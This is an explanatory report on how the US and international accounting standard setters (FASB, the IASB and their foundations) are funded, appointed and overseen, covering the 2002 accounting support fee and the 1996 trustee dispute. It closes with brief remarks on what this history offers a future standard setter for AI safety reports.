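# How accounting standard setters are funded and overseen, and what that offers an AI reporting standard setter

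## What an accounting standard setter does and what its independence requires

An accounting standard is a rule for how a company must measure and report some part of its finances, such as when a sale counts as revenue, when a loss has to appear, or what an asset is worth on the balance sheet. A standard setter writes these rules. In the United States, it is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which began work in 1973 and whose rules make up most of generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Most other countries use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), known as IFRS. Both boards are private, but public companies have to follow their standards. The boards need funding and oversight, and the companies best placed to provide both are the ones whose reported profits depend on the rules.

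### How a rule changes profit

A company can count its cash, but the profit it calculates depends on rules about what to include and how to value each item.

Bitcoin is a clear example because FASB recently changed how companies account for it, and one large holder's accounts show the effect. The law firm Fenwick's *FASB Issues Significant Update on Accounting for Crypto Assets* explains that under the old rule, a company recorded its coins at the price it had paid. If their value fell below the recorded figure, the company took a loss, and it could not write them back up if the price recovered. In December 2023 FASB replaced this with fair value, roughly the market price. Companies now revalue their coins each reporting period and include the change, up or down, in net income, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases Standard on Crypto Assets*. The new rule took effect for financial years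 beginning after December 15, 2024.

Strategy, a company that exists largely to hold bitcoin, reported $180.0 million of losses on its coins in the second quarter of 2024, under the old rule. In the same quarter of 2025, under the new rule, it reported operating income of about $14.03 billion, of which $14.0 billion was a gain on coins it had not sold. After bitcoin's price fell, the company made a net loss of $8.22 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with net income of $10.02 billion a year before (Tolomia, 2026, *Strategy swings to an $8.2 billion loss*). Its sales to customers hardly changed over that year, with revenue going from $114.5 million to $122.4 million.

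The price of bitcoin caused much of this. The old rule would also have produced losses in a falling market, but it would have shown none of the $14.0 billion gain. Bloomberg's *Strategy Has $17.44 Billion Unrealized Fourth-Quarter Loss* (2026) attributed the company's multibillion-dollar swings between profit and loss to the accounting change. The revaluations themselves did not change how much cash the company had.

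Companies care about this because lenders write limits into loan agreements that depend on reported figures, and boards tie executives' pay to them. Lugo, in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress*, points out that a FASB decision can trigger a loan limit or alter executive pay without changing the company's cash. An executive who expects a new standard to cut reported profit has a reason to try to stop it, even if it would give investors a more accurate picture.

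### The American chain

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to protect investors and gave it power to set accounting rules for issuers, the companies that sell securities to the public and file reports with the SEC. The SEC has mostly left this work to private bodies, which it has relied on throughout its history to develop accounting principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* (2025). Since 1973 that body has been FASB. The legal link between the two is the SEC's recognition of FASB's standards as "generally accepted" under the securities laws.

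FASB's parent is the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF), a nonprofit whose trustees appoint FASB's members, draw up its budget and review its performance, but do not write standards. This structure goes back to a 1972 study known as the Wheat Report. According to the FAF's *From the President's Desk*, the study recommended a foundation separate from every existing professional body, with trustees whose main duty would be to appoint the board and raise its money. FASB has seven full-time members. Issuers pay for most of its work through the accounting support fee, a yearly charge that Congress made compulsory in 2002.

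Companies and their auditors are at the bottom of the chain. An issuer prepares its accounts under FASB's standards and files them with the SEC. It hires an outside auditor to give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under those standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors. It is easy to confuse with FASB because the same 2002 law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, provides for both bodies' fees. However, the SEC has much more control over the PCAOB. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and must approve its budget, but only reviews FASB's fee.

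### The international chain

There is no world securities regulator to play the SEC's part, so a group of national and regional authorities oversees international standard setting. The IFRS Foundation, a nonprofit, houses two boards: the IASB, which writes accounting standards, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes standards for what companies disclose about sustainability. The IFRS Foundation's *Trustees and Monitoring Board agree updated MoU* (2023) describes three tiers, with the two boards at the bottom. Above them, the foundation's trustees are responsible for strategy, funding and due process, the procedure of consultation and voting that a standard must pass through. The trustees answer to a Monitoring Board of capital market authorities, the public bodies that decide what companies in their jurisdictions must report. IAS Plus' *Overview of the structure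 of the IFRS Foundation, IASB, and ISSB* states that the Monitoring Board was created in February 2009 and has the power to approve trustee appointments.

The two chains look alike, with public authorities at the top, trustees in the middle and technical experts below, but they differ in legal force. FASB's standards bind American issuers because one agency with statutory power recognises them, and a statute makes those issuers fund FASB. The IASB's standards bind a company only if its own country requires or permits them, and the IFRS Foundation has no power to tax.

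### Independent of whom?

People who call a standard setter independent may mean any of three things, and having one of them is no guarantee of the others.

People who call a standard setter independent usually mean that it is independent of the companies that report under its standards. Neither a company nor its audit firm should be able to get a standard softened or delayed because it helps pay for or staff the board. Much of the protection comes from rules about individuals. Lugo describes an ethics check in which finalists for a FASB seat may have to list everything they own and, before they start, sell shares that could look like a conflict of interest. The IASB relies more on members disclosing their interests and standing aside from particular decisions.

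None of this keeps out people from industry, and the FAF does not try to. One recent call for a new FASB member asked for significant experience of preparing company accounts, for instance as a chief financial officer. In November 2026, the trustees appointed Brent Woodford, an executive at Disney, which has to follow FASB's rules (Umesh, 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). Richard Jones, FASB's current chair, spent more than 30 years at the audit firm Ernst & Young. The board probably could not do without such people, since few others know how large companies put their accounts together. Selling their shares removes a financial interest, but they still bring the outlook they formed over a long career preparing or auditing company accounts.

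Independence from the regulator means that the board can reach conclusions the regulator would not have chosen. FASB has only part of this independence, by design. In the policy statement that recognised FASB under the 2002 law, the SEC (2003) wrote that FASB "must use independent judgment in setting standards" and that the agency does not dictate the outcome of its projects. But the SEC also required FASB's conclusions to serve investor protection, and in practice the SEC decides whether they do. It could hardly have promised more, because the law holds it responsible for the rules no matter who writes them.

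Legislators can also respond to industry complaints by settling an accounting question by statute. A dispute over crypto custody shows how this might happen. In March 2022 SEC staff issued guidance that firms holding crypto assets for customers should record a liability, and a matching asset, on their own balance sheets. Industry and members of Congress objected that this departed from established accounting, and the SEC rescinded the guidance in January 2025. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that the House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act that July, a bill that would forbid the SEC and the banking regulators to require such treatment. Although FASB did not write the guidance, a similar bill could also reverse a FASB standard.

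These kinds of independence can conflict. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 – present)* says the compulsory fee freed the FAF from fundraising and made FASB less dependent on companies and auditors, but raised a new worry about government intervention in FASB's funding and agenda. In 1996, however, FASB stayed independent of companies only because the SEC had power over it. That year the SEC came to see proposals from a group of corporate finance executives as an attempt to bring the FAF under companies' control. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, threatened to withdraw recognition unless trustees representing the public interest held a majority, and the FAF changed its membership.

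### Five levers

Anyone who wants to influence a standard setter can do so in five ways: through its funding, its appointments, its agenda, its recognition, and the power to overturn a finished standard.

Money is the most obvious source of influence over a standard setter. A funder can stop paying, pay less, or signal that it is considering either. FASB's operating and support expenses were only $46.1 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and accounting support fees covered $42.9 million of that. Strategy's paper gain in a single quarter was about 300 times FASB's expenses for the year. Many large companies could easily fund the whole board, so it matters whether they pay by choice or because they must. A compulsory fee takes this influence away from individual companies but gives some of it to whoever reviews the budget. At the IFRS Foundation, the trustees have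 to raise the money, and the contributors they approach can refuse.

Appointments influence a standard setter more slowly and less visibly. The FAF makes the final choice of both its own trustees and FASB's members, but the SEC expects to hear about an intended appointment beforehand and expects the FAF to consider its views. In August 2026 the FAF named Hillary Salo, FASB's vice chair and a former partner at the audit firm KPMG, as FASB's next chair from July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). The international system has an additional approval step. ESG Post's *IFRS Foundation appoints Steven Maijoor and Sam Woods to top leadership roles* reports that the trustees chose Woods to chair the IASB, while the Monitoring Board also approved the choice of Maijoor to chair the trustees. In both systems, whoever controls the trustees' seats eventually controls the board's,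 and the 1996 dispute was over the trustees' seats.

Term length also affects independence. FASB's chair serves one seven-year term and cannot be reappointed. Other members serve five years and may serve five more, so a member in a first term has some reason to stay on good terms with the trustees.

Whoever controls the agenda decides which problems get a standard. FASB's charter gives it exclusive authority over its own agenda, according to the encyclopedia entry *Financial Accounting Standards Board*, but the SEC's 2003 statement qualifies that authority considerably. SEC staff refer issues to FASB and expect it to address them in good time. If FASB thinks an issue is unsuitable, or cannot resolve it on the SEC's schedule, it must promptly notify the SEC and propose another way to resolve it. The IFRS Foundation's trustees have less direct control. According to the foundation, they may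 amend the procedure that its boards must follow, and a longer procedure means fewer standards.

Companies can often get much of what they want from delay. FASB issued rules in 2024 that require companies to break down their major costs for investors, and by mid-2026 some companies were calling for more time. Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026) reports that Jones told a conference in June that the deadline stood. Outsiders can easily credit a board for a public refusal like that, but they can't easily count the projects it never started because it expected opposition.

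Recognition makes the board's standards binding. In 2003 the SEC undertook to keep monitoring whether FASB met the legal criteria for recognition, and to revise its statement if FASB did not. It also observed that the law doesn't limit how many private bodies it may recognise, so a rival to FASB is legally possible. Withdrawing recognition would be a drastic and awkward step, because the SEC would then have to find another source of standards or write them itself, but the events of 1996 suggest that the threat can be enough. Many national authorities recognise IFRS standards separately, so the IASB would probably survive if one withdrew its recognition, but no single authority has the standing to protect the IASB as Levitt protected FASB.

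The last lever is overturning a standard, which leaves the standard setter itself intact. FASB's standards apply to issuers "unless the Commission directs otherwise", and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly preserved the SEC's authority to set accounting standards. The SEC described its past refusals to accept a FASB standard as rare. That is only partly reassuring, because a board that knows what the SEC will reject may never propose it. Congress can also overturn a standard by passing a law, without finding that FASB did anything wrong.

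### The counterpart in AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish safety reports, which describe a model's risks, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. A safety report's contents, like a company's reported profit, depend on earlier choices about what to measure and include, and developers have the same kind of interest in who makes those choices as companies do in accounting. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, called financial accounting "an obvious referent for AI assurance" in *Financial Assurance* (2024), and described a system in which private bodies lead in writing standards while regulators contribute and oversee. Whoever sets the content of safety reports will need money to pay people who understand the models, and enough authority that developers cannot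 ignore requirements they dislike. Developers are the most readily available source of the money and of many of the people.

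## 1973–2002: FASB depends on voluntary contributions

For its first three decades, FASB's money came from publication sales and voluntary contributions. Most of the contributions came from audit firms and from companies that reported under its standards. The people who designed this arrangement saw it as an improvement, because until 1973 the accounting profession had written the rules by itself.

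### From a part-time board to FASB

GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (1996), a study by the agency that audits and investigates for Congress, describes how accounting standards were set before FASB. The SEC delegated the work to the accounting profession in 1938, and the Accounting Principles Board took it over in 1959. The board's 18 members were part-time volunteers who all belonged to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's membership body. In the late 1960s, increased corporate mergers and more complicated business practices led to a wave of criticism of company accounts. Several study groups found that investors and creditors had no meaningful part in writing the standards, and that the profession's standard setters lacked the means to produce good ones on time.

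The AICPA appointed the Wheat committee in 1971 to look for a remedy. The committee wanted to keep the work in private hands but move it from the AICPA to a full-time, salaried board. The foundation above the board would draw on companies, users of accounts and academics as well as accountants. When FASB opened in 1973, its members had to cut all ties with their former employers.

FASB also needed authority over issuers, which it got from Accounting Series Release 150, a policy statement the SEC issued on December 20, 1973. The SEC's *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003) explains that the 1973 release recognised FASB's standards as "authoritative" unless the SEC decided otherwise. The SEC reasoned that private expertise and resources would benefit investors.

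The release did not address FASB's funding, and it gave FASB no statutory protection, since the SEC had written it and could amend it. In 1976 a House subcommittee recommended that the SEC write the standards instead, and in 1977 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wanted a federal body to do so. The SEC continued to support FASB, but said it would step in if FASB failed to act within a reasonable time. In the late 1970s the SEC nullified a FASB standard on accounting for oil and gas, the only one it had nullified by 1996.

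### Who paid, and who chose the trustees

In 1995, FASB got 68 percent of its operating revenue from selling subscriptions and publications and 32 percent from contributions, according to GAO. The accounting profession gave 55 percent of the contributions, industry 37 percent and everyone else 8 percent. Contributions from the profession therefore made up about 18 percent of FASB's operating revenue, and those from industry about 12 percent.

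The split was much the same in 2001. Cheney's *No more donations* reports $14.74 million from publications that year and $6.6 million from contributions. The five largest audit firms gave $3.54 million, more than half of all contributions. By tradition they gave equal amounts, which works out at about $708,000 each. Companies and banks gave about $2 million, and the AICPA gave $2 for each of its members, or roughly $700,000.

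Contributions fell by a fifth in 2002, to $5.3 million. One of the five firms, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in scandal. The other four gave a total of $2.5 million, or about $625,000 each, so they too had cut their contributions. The AICPA gave nothing. Its spokesperson said that FASB had enough in reserve and that the new Sarbanes-Oxley Act discouraged the profession from contributing. The FAF had to draw $3.75 million from its reserves that year. The drop in contributions doesn't look like punishment for an unwelcome standard, but it shows how quickly FASB could lose funding, because a handful of firms supplied most of the money and could give less whenever they liked.

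In *Funding FASB*, the accounting professors Paul Miller and Paul Bahnson questioned whether publication sales were a safer source of funding than contributions. A buyer gets something in return, but they wondered how many of the sales were "contributions in disguise". They also objected that investors could read a company's annual report for free but had to pay for the standards they needed to interpret it.

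The groups that gave the money also had a large say in choosing the trustees. Representatives of eight sponsoring organisations elected 13 of the FAF's 16 trustees, and the other trustees elected the remaining three. The sponsors included the AICPA and the Financial Executives Institute (FEI), whose members were corporate finance executives. The others represented management accountants, securities firms, investment analysts, accounting academics and, through two separate bodies, state and local government finance officials. Government officials were included because the FAF also housed the board that wrote accounting standards for state and local governments. In June 1996, with two seats vacant, five trustees came from business and investment, four from the accounting profession, three from government and one from a university, and one represented the public at large.

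The trustees could also make standards harder to pass, and in 1990 they raised the number of votes FASB needed from four of seven to five. Companies strongly backed the change. Some former board members told GAO that its only purpose was to limit the number of new standards, while company groups said it kept out standards that would bring no lasting improvement. GAO had supported the rule, so it was more than a favour to industry. Still, the trustees had done something companies wanted without any donor having to threaten to stop paying.

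### The 1996 dispute over trustees

Companies had already won one large fight with FASB by then. In the early 1990s the board tried to make companies count stock options as an expense, which would have reduced reported profits. Senator Carl Levin recalled in the Congressional Record in 2002 that corporations and audit firms fought the plan until FASB could get only a footnote showing what the expense would have been.

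Early in 1996, an FEI committee wrote to the FAF's chair that FASB's "process is broken and in need of substantive repair" (Miller, 2002, *Viewing the 1996 FAF restructuring as policy making*). In a June speech, Levitt said the group wanted FASB to have fewer members, working part-time with a smaller staff, and an outside corporate body to control its agenda (Levitt, 1996, *Remarks by Chairman Arthur Levitt*). A standard would need four of five votes, which Levitt said would give corporate interests an effective veto.

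FEI's complaint about speed had some merit. Levitt (1995), in *Remarks by Arthur Levitt*, had told the trustees a few months earlier that FASB took an inordinate amount of time over important issues. But in 1996 he was disturbed that the trustees, whose job was to protect the board, had largely kept quiet while companies attacked it. He partly blamed the way trustees were chosen, since FEI had made the proposals and was also one of the organisations that elected trustees.

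In a letter of April 22, Levitt (1996) asked the FAF to fill a majority of its trustee seats with people who had a record of public service and no conflict of interest, and to let the SEC approve appointments. If the FAF responded promptly, he wrote, the SEC would not need to pursue "a direct solution" by amending Release 150. He did not say what the amendments would be, but the release was the basis of FASB's authority over issuers.

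Cook (1996), the FAF's president, refused both requests on May 20. He wrote that Levitt's suggestions together would give the SEC control of the FAF and remove standard setting from the private sector. He said the trustees had already rejected letting an outside body control FASB's agenda and were about to appoint two public trustees to seats that finance executives had held. Levitt (1996) replied the next day, welcoming the FAF's answer to FEI but noting that FEI's letter was several months old. He still wanted an independent majority and warned that the SEC would take "whatever steps necessary" to carry out its mandate.

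Members of Congress sided with the FAF. Cox (1996), a Republican representative from California, pointed out that no statute gave the SEC power to approve the trustees. Gramm (1996), who chaired the Senate's securities subcommittee, thought that filling even half the seats with public members would turn the FAF into a front for government standard setting. The investment analysts' association was also cautious, although analysts rely on company accounts and might have been expected to support Levitt. Caccese (1996) wrote on its behalf that any change should not endanger the expertise and independence of the existing bodies.

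The two sides settled on July 8. The FAF named three new public trustees, chosen in consultation with the SEC, and planned to invite a fourth. GAO reports that the two sides agreed on a balance between public members and those from the sponsoring groups. Levitt did not get his majority, and he had stopped pressing for the power to approve trustees. The FAF had planned to give up three seats held by companies and one held by the accounting profession. Under that plan, the public at large would have five trustees instead of one, business and investment would have four, and the profession would have three.

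Levitt had stopped companies from taking over FASB's agenda by using a policy statement that the SEC could rewrite, but the settlement did not change the donations. The sponsoring organisations also kept nominating trustees until July 2002, when the FAF changed its by-laws to make appointments more independent, according to the trade report *parent votes to hike independence*.

### The request to Enron

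Enron, an energy company that had kept large debts off its balance sheet, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Two months later, the chairman of a Senate committee investigating Enron disclosed that an accounting standard setter had asked the company for money.

The standard setter was the IASB, which was taking on its present form in 2001. Early that year, Enron received a request for $500,000 over five years, according to Hitt and Schroeder's *Enron Hoped to Extend Influence To International Accounting Group*, which cites an email from Arthur Andersen, which had been Enron's auditor. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve who led the trustees of the IASB's parent foundation, acknowledged that his organisation had made the request, according to CFO.com's *Is the Financial Accounting Standards Board's independence in jeopardy?*. Enron responded by asking whether a gift would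 give it special access to the rule-making process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame*.

This is good evidence of what one potential donor hoped to get for its money, but much weaker evidence about the IASB. Nothing in these reports shows that the foundation offered access or that the board changed a standard for Enron, and Volcker denied that the IASB had received any money from the company. Enron's $100,000 a year would also have been less than 2 percent of the IASB's corporate support in 2001, which Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors* puts at about $6 million. Five other donors would not let the IASB name them, so outsiders could not easily find out whether anyone else had asked the same question.

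FASB was not involved in the request, but it also raised money from companies with a stake in its decisions. Its critics could now point to a company that had asked what it would get in return for a donation.

### The argument over voluntary money

Those who defended the old system were mostly defending private standard setting, and donations were one part of that system. In his May 1996 letter, Cook cited the Wheat committee's recommendation of broad financial and institutional support. The idea seems to have been that no single group could dominate if many contributed, and that people would more readily accept standards they had helped to produce. Cook also relied on the rule that kept the trustees, who raised the money, out of technical matters, so that they had no say in what a standard required.

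FASB's record gives this defence some support. In 1992 the board made companies record the health benefits they had promised to retired workers as a liability. According to Levitt, General Motors had to record a new liability of $36 billion, which reduced its shareholders' equity from $42 billion to $6 billion. A board afraid of its corporate donors would probably not have done that. Miller and Bahnson, who wanted the donations to end, said they had found no evidence that FASB had ever responded to its donors.

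They opposed donations anyway, because donors expected something in return and the public could reasonably suspect that they got it. Miller recalled a trustee asking him in the 1980s, while the FAF was choosing a new FASB chair, "Don't you think it's time the people who pay the bills get their way?" This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that donors could have influenced FASB through the choice of its chair, without anyone altering a standard.

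Miller and Bahnson were nearly as worried about government money. An early House bill would have had the Treasury collect fees for FASB each year. It would also have required FASB to make its rules so clear that there could be no question about compliance, which they took as a sign that Congress was already trying to influence FASB. They preferred an endowment funded by a charge of a tenth of a cent on each share traded, which would raise about $3 million a day and reach $400 million after 133 trading days. At a 5 percent return, the endowment would pay for a $20 million annual budget. That would soon have been too little, since the FAF put FASB's costs for 2003 at about $25 million.

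On June 26, 2002, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a draft bill about FASB that did not address its funding. That morning's news was that WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The opening statements in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Financial Accounting Standards Board Act* (2002) focus more on weak standards than on who paid for them. The subcommittee's chairman, Cliff Stearns, complained that FASB had spent 26 years considering when companies should record revenue. But he also asked the witnesses about funding and put a letter from Volcker on the record. Volcker wanted more assured financing for both FASB and the IASB, "free from threats of withholding funds", whether from business or from politics.

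The Senate Banking Committee went further in its report, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), published on July 3 after ten hearings. It wrote that its witnesses "overwhelmingly agreed" that FASB and the PCAOB each needed a guaranteed source of money to protect their independence. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the senators that restoring confidence required funding that did not depend on people with a stake in the outcome. Several witnesses described funders withholding voluntary money from earlier attempts to oversee auditors. The committee cited no case of a donor buying or blocking a FASB standard, but it argued that FASB should not have to ask for money from the firms and companies that its rules affected.

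The committee's bill, which became law at the end of July, replaced the contributions with the accounting support fee. FASB stopped accepting contributions at the end of 2002, before the SEC had settled how the fee would work. Cheney reports that the FAF took another $1.75 million from its reserves in January 2003.

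## 2002–2003: Congress creates the accounting support fee and the SEC recognizes FASB

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002. Two of its sections replaced the donations that had left FASB dependent on the firms and companies its rules affected. Section 108 sets the conditions under which the SEC may treat a private body's standards as "generally accepted", and Section 109 makes issuers pay for that body. Neither section names FASB, so in theory another organisation could have applied for the role. On August 16, FASB's chair, Robert Herz, and the head of the FAF's trustees, Manuel Johnson, asked the SEC to keep FASB in that role. The SEC agreed in April 2003, and the first bills went out that August.

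### What Section 108 asks of a private body

Since 1973 FASB's authority had rested on a policy statement that the SEC could amend. Section 108, printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), gave recognition a basis in statute by adding a subsection to the Securities Act of 1933. Under it, the SEC may recognise the standards of a body that meets five conditions:

- It is a private entity.
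- It has trustees who serve the public interest, and most of them have no association with a registered audit firm and had none in the two years before they joined.
- It gets its funding in the way Section 109 lays down.
- It has procedures for considering changes to accounting rules promptly, by majority vote, when new issues or business practices make changes necessary.
- When it adopts a standard, it considers the need to keep standards current and how far international convergence would serve the public and investors.

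The SEC must also find that the body can help it do its job. At a minimum, the body must be able to make financial reporting more accurate and effective and protect investors better. Each year the body must give the SEC and the public a report with its audited accounts.

Section 108's condition on trustees restricts only auditors, so it allows executives of the companies that follow the standards to hold a majority of the seats, even though Levitt had fought the FAF over corporate influence among its trustees six years earlier. The FAF continued to appoint such executives. The Financial Accounting Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* (2005) lists four trustees who joined in January 2005: the comptroller of General Electric, the chief accounting officer of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston, the chief executive of Deloitte's American firm, and a professor.

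The voting condition does limit the trustees, because the five-vote rule they introduced in 1990 would be hard to reconcile with a law that requires a majority vote.

Under the law, the SEC "may" recognise a standard-setting body but does not have to. The SEC also keeps its own authority to set standards, so it could leave FASB in place and still write its own rule on a single subject.

### From budget to bill

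Section 109 requires the standard setter to adopt a budget for each financial year, following its own procedures, at least a month before the year begins. The accounting support fee may cover the whole budget. The PCAOB must subtract from its budget the registration and annual fees it received from audit firms in the previous year, but FASB has no such deduction.

The law also caps each year's fee at the body's "recoverable budget expenses", which may include running costs, capital spending and accrued items. FASB can't use the fee to build the kind of endowment Miller and Bahnson had proposed, so it has to submit a new fee for review every year.

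One or more "designated collection agents" must assess and collect the fee on FASB's behalf, and the FAF chose the PCAOB for this role. In each of the first two years, FASB paid the PCAOB about $209,000, roughly 1 percent of the money raised. The PCAOB has no say over the total. The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2003), a notice of the proposed funding rules, includes the PCAOB's statement that it would not be responsible for calculating FASB's fee.

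The last step is the legal duty to pay. Section 109 added a clause to Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the law under which companies file their reports. It requires every issuer to pay its share of a "reasonable" fee determined under Section 109. An issuer that does not pay therefore violates securities law, and the SEC can take action against it. Without the clause, the FAF might have had to sue thousands of companies for small debts.

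### The allocation formula

Congress wrote the formula for dividing the fee into the Act:

**Issuer's share = total fee due from issuers × (issuer's average monthly market capitalization ÷ the combined average monthly market capitalization of all issuers charged)**

Market capitalization is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The averages cover the 12 months before the budget year begins. In practice, the PCAOB uses the closing price on the last day of each month of the previous calendar year and counts only common stock. One commenter wanted preferred stock included, but the PCAOB thought deciding whether each company's preferred stock resembled equity or debt would be too much work.

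If the total fee is $20 million and the issuers charged have a combined market value of $10 trillion, each issuer owes $2 for every $1 million of its own market value. The table applies this rate to four invented issuers under the 2003 rules.

| Issuer | Average market value | Value counted | Share of total | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large company | $250 billion | $250 billion | 2.5% | $500,000 |
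| Small company | $100 million | $100 million | 0.001% | $200 |
| Mutual fund | $1 billion | $100 million | 0.001% | $200 |
| Very small company | $20 million | None | None | $0 |

The fund pays the same as a company a tenth of its size because the rules count only 10 percent of an investment company's value. The PCAOB reasoned that audits of funds are simpler and that many funds own shares in companies that have already paid. One commenter thought the 90 percent reduction was too large but offered no data. The PCAOB kept the reduction because of another commenter's comparison of audit fees.

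The example is close to the real figures for 2003. FASB's first fee was $19.7 million, and a blog post from that August, *PCAOB Starts Sending Out Bills* (2003), put the largest bill, thought to be General Electric's, at about $500,000. That would be about 2.5 percent of the total, whereas each of the five big audit firms had supplied nearly 11 percent of all contributions in 2001. The largest payer under the new system also could not legally withhold its share.

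Most issuers pay very little. The PCAOB (2003) billed about 5,200 companies and 3,300 investment companies for its own fee, which follows the same formula. About 62 percent of them owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 owed 87 percent of the total. If FASB's fee was spread the same way, those 1,000 issuers paid FASB an average of about $17,000 each. Two decades later, FASB's 2024 fee came from a similar number of issuers, 8,706 according to CFO Dive (2026), at an average of about $4,900 each.

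The formula also shields FASB's income from swings in the stock market. It divides FASB's budget among issuers, so if every share price fell by half, each issuer's bill would stay the same. Revenue from the charge on share trading that Miller and Bahnson preferred would have risen and fallen with trading volume.

A company can't lower its fee by staying on good terms with FASB, and FASB doesn't lose income over a controversial standard unless issuers break the law by refusing to pay. However, the fee doesn't depend on how much a company uses FASB's work, so two companies with the same market value pay the same amount even if one has far more complicated accounts.

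### Who pays nothing

The Act puts the fee on "each issuer" but allows the standard setter to treat classes of issuers differently. The exemptions come from the PCAOB's funding rules, which the SEC approved on August 1, 2003. Under those rules, the following issuers had a share of zero:

- companies with an average market value in the United States of $25 million or less, and investment companies worth $250 million or less
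- issuers whose only public securities are debt, since the formula in the Act uses equity
- issuers with no publicly available share price, or no net asset value in the case of a fund, at least once a month
- issuers that do not have to file audited accounts, and employee stock purchase and savings plans
- bankrupt issuers that file modified reports

Bills are rounded to the nearest $100, so a share of less than $50 also becomes zero.

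Some commenters wanted every issuer to pay, or suggested a minimum fee for small ones. The PCAOB answered that it could not consistently get reliable market data for issuers below its thresholds. It later raised the thresholds, and its current *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them as $75 million for companies and $500 million for investment companies.

An organisation that is not an issuer on the day of the calculation owes nothing for that year. This exempts private companies and nonprofits, although FASB also writes standards for them, and companies that file reports with the SEC voluntarily. Foreign companies with shares traded in the United States do pay, but they owed only $536,000 of the first year's fee, or under 3 percent.

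Congress amended Section 109 in 2010 to make brokers and dealers contribute too, but only to the PCAOB, as the current text of *Accounting standards* in the U.S. Code shows.

### Keeping the money apart from Congress and donors

A compulsory charge under federal law looks much like a tax, and Congress normally decides each year how agencies may spend tax revenue. Annual control over FASB's fees would have given legislators a regular chance to punish it for a standard they disliked. To prevent this, Section 109 provides that fees and other receipts "shall not be considered public monies of the United States", and that nothing in the section makes FASB or the PCAOB subject to the procedures by which Congress authorises or appropriates public funds.

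These clauses keep FASB out of the annual budget process, but Congress can still amend the Act. Despite them, the White House budget office later decided that FASB's spending of the fee was subject to automatic federal spending cuts, as the SEC noted in its order on the 2025 fee.

A third clause allows FASB to have other sources of income, such as publication sales, as long as none of them endangers its "actual and perceived independence" in the SEC's judgment. The word "perceived" would have let the SEC object to the old donations without any evidence that they had influenced FASB.

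The Act leaves the SEC to decide whether FASB may accept contributions, although Cheney reported in 2003 that the compulsory fee "precludes" FASB from doing so. In practice, the effect was the same as a ban. The FAF told the SEC that neither it nor its boards would take contributions from the accounting profession, and the FAF's accounts show no cash donations to FASB from any source in 2003 or 2004. The $123,000 of "contributions" listed for FASB in 2004 consists of donated services, such as the work of trustees who waived their pay.

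In early 2003 the FAF and the SEC were still discussing whether the FAF should keep the income from publication sales. A FAF executive told Cheney that the money might go into the reserve fund. He thought the fund should ideally cover a year's operating expenses, which it did not at the time.

FASB kept selling publications, which brought in $11.3 million after direct costs in 2003 and $11.4 million in 2004. The fee now covered nearly all of FASB's running costs, so the FAF could save much of this money. The FAF's reserve fund grew from $20.6 million at the end of 2003 to $39.8 million a year later, mostly from operating cash and the rest from investment returns. That was more than the whole foundation had spent in 2004, and would have let FASB operate for more than a year if payments had stopped. But readers still had to pay for copies of the standards, even though companies were now funding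 the board's work through the fee.

### Review and approval

Section 109 gives the SEC more power over the PCAOB's funding than over FASB's. The PCAOB's budget is "subject to approval" by the SEC, and the PCAOB sets its fee "with the approval of the Commission". FASB's budget needs approval only under the FAF's own procedures, and its fee is "subject to review". The Act does not define "review" or specify what happens if the SEC objects.

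On August 1, 2003, the SEC issued separate orders on the PCAOB and FASB. It ordered that the PCAOB's budget and fee "are approved". In its *Order Regarding Review of FASB Accounting Support Fee* (2003), the SEC instead determined that FASB's fee was consistent with Section 109 and that FASB could act on that determination.

Approval has since become a detailed process. The SEC (2006) adopted a rule setting out how it handles the PCAOB's budget. For the 2026 budget, the PCAOB first sent the SEC a preliminary budget with a justification. SEC staff reviewed the PCAOB's programs, projects and cost estimates and met with PCAOB staff several times. The SEC responded with a "passback" letter on November 26, 2025, and the PCAOB adopted its budget on December 19 and submitted it for approval.

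The result was a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget* (2026). The fee fell by 18.4 percent, board members' pay by 42 percent and the chairman's by 52 percent. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the SEC also told the PCAOB it expected quarterly meetings and written quarterly updates on its operations. A regulator that can review a body's programs and cut its members' pay has considerable influence over what that body does.

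Review gives the SEC less influence, but still lets it press FASB for a smaller budget. Although the SEC has no express power to write that budget, issuers only have to pay a reasonable fee determined in accordance with Section 109. If the SEC found that FASB's fee did not meet that description, companies would have a strong argument for not paying it. Recognition also depends on funding under Section 109, so an objection to the fee could threaten FASB's authority as well as its income.

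People often ignore this distinction when they describe the fees. CFO Dive wrote that the SEC "approved" FASB's fee for 2026, and the PCAOB's guidance to issuers describes both fees as approved by the SEC.

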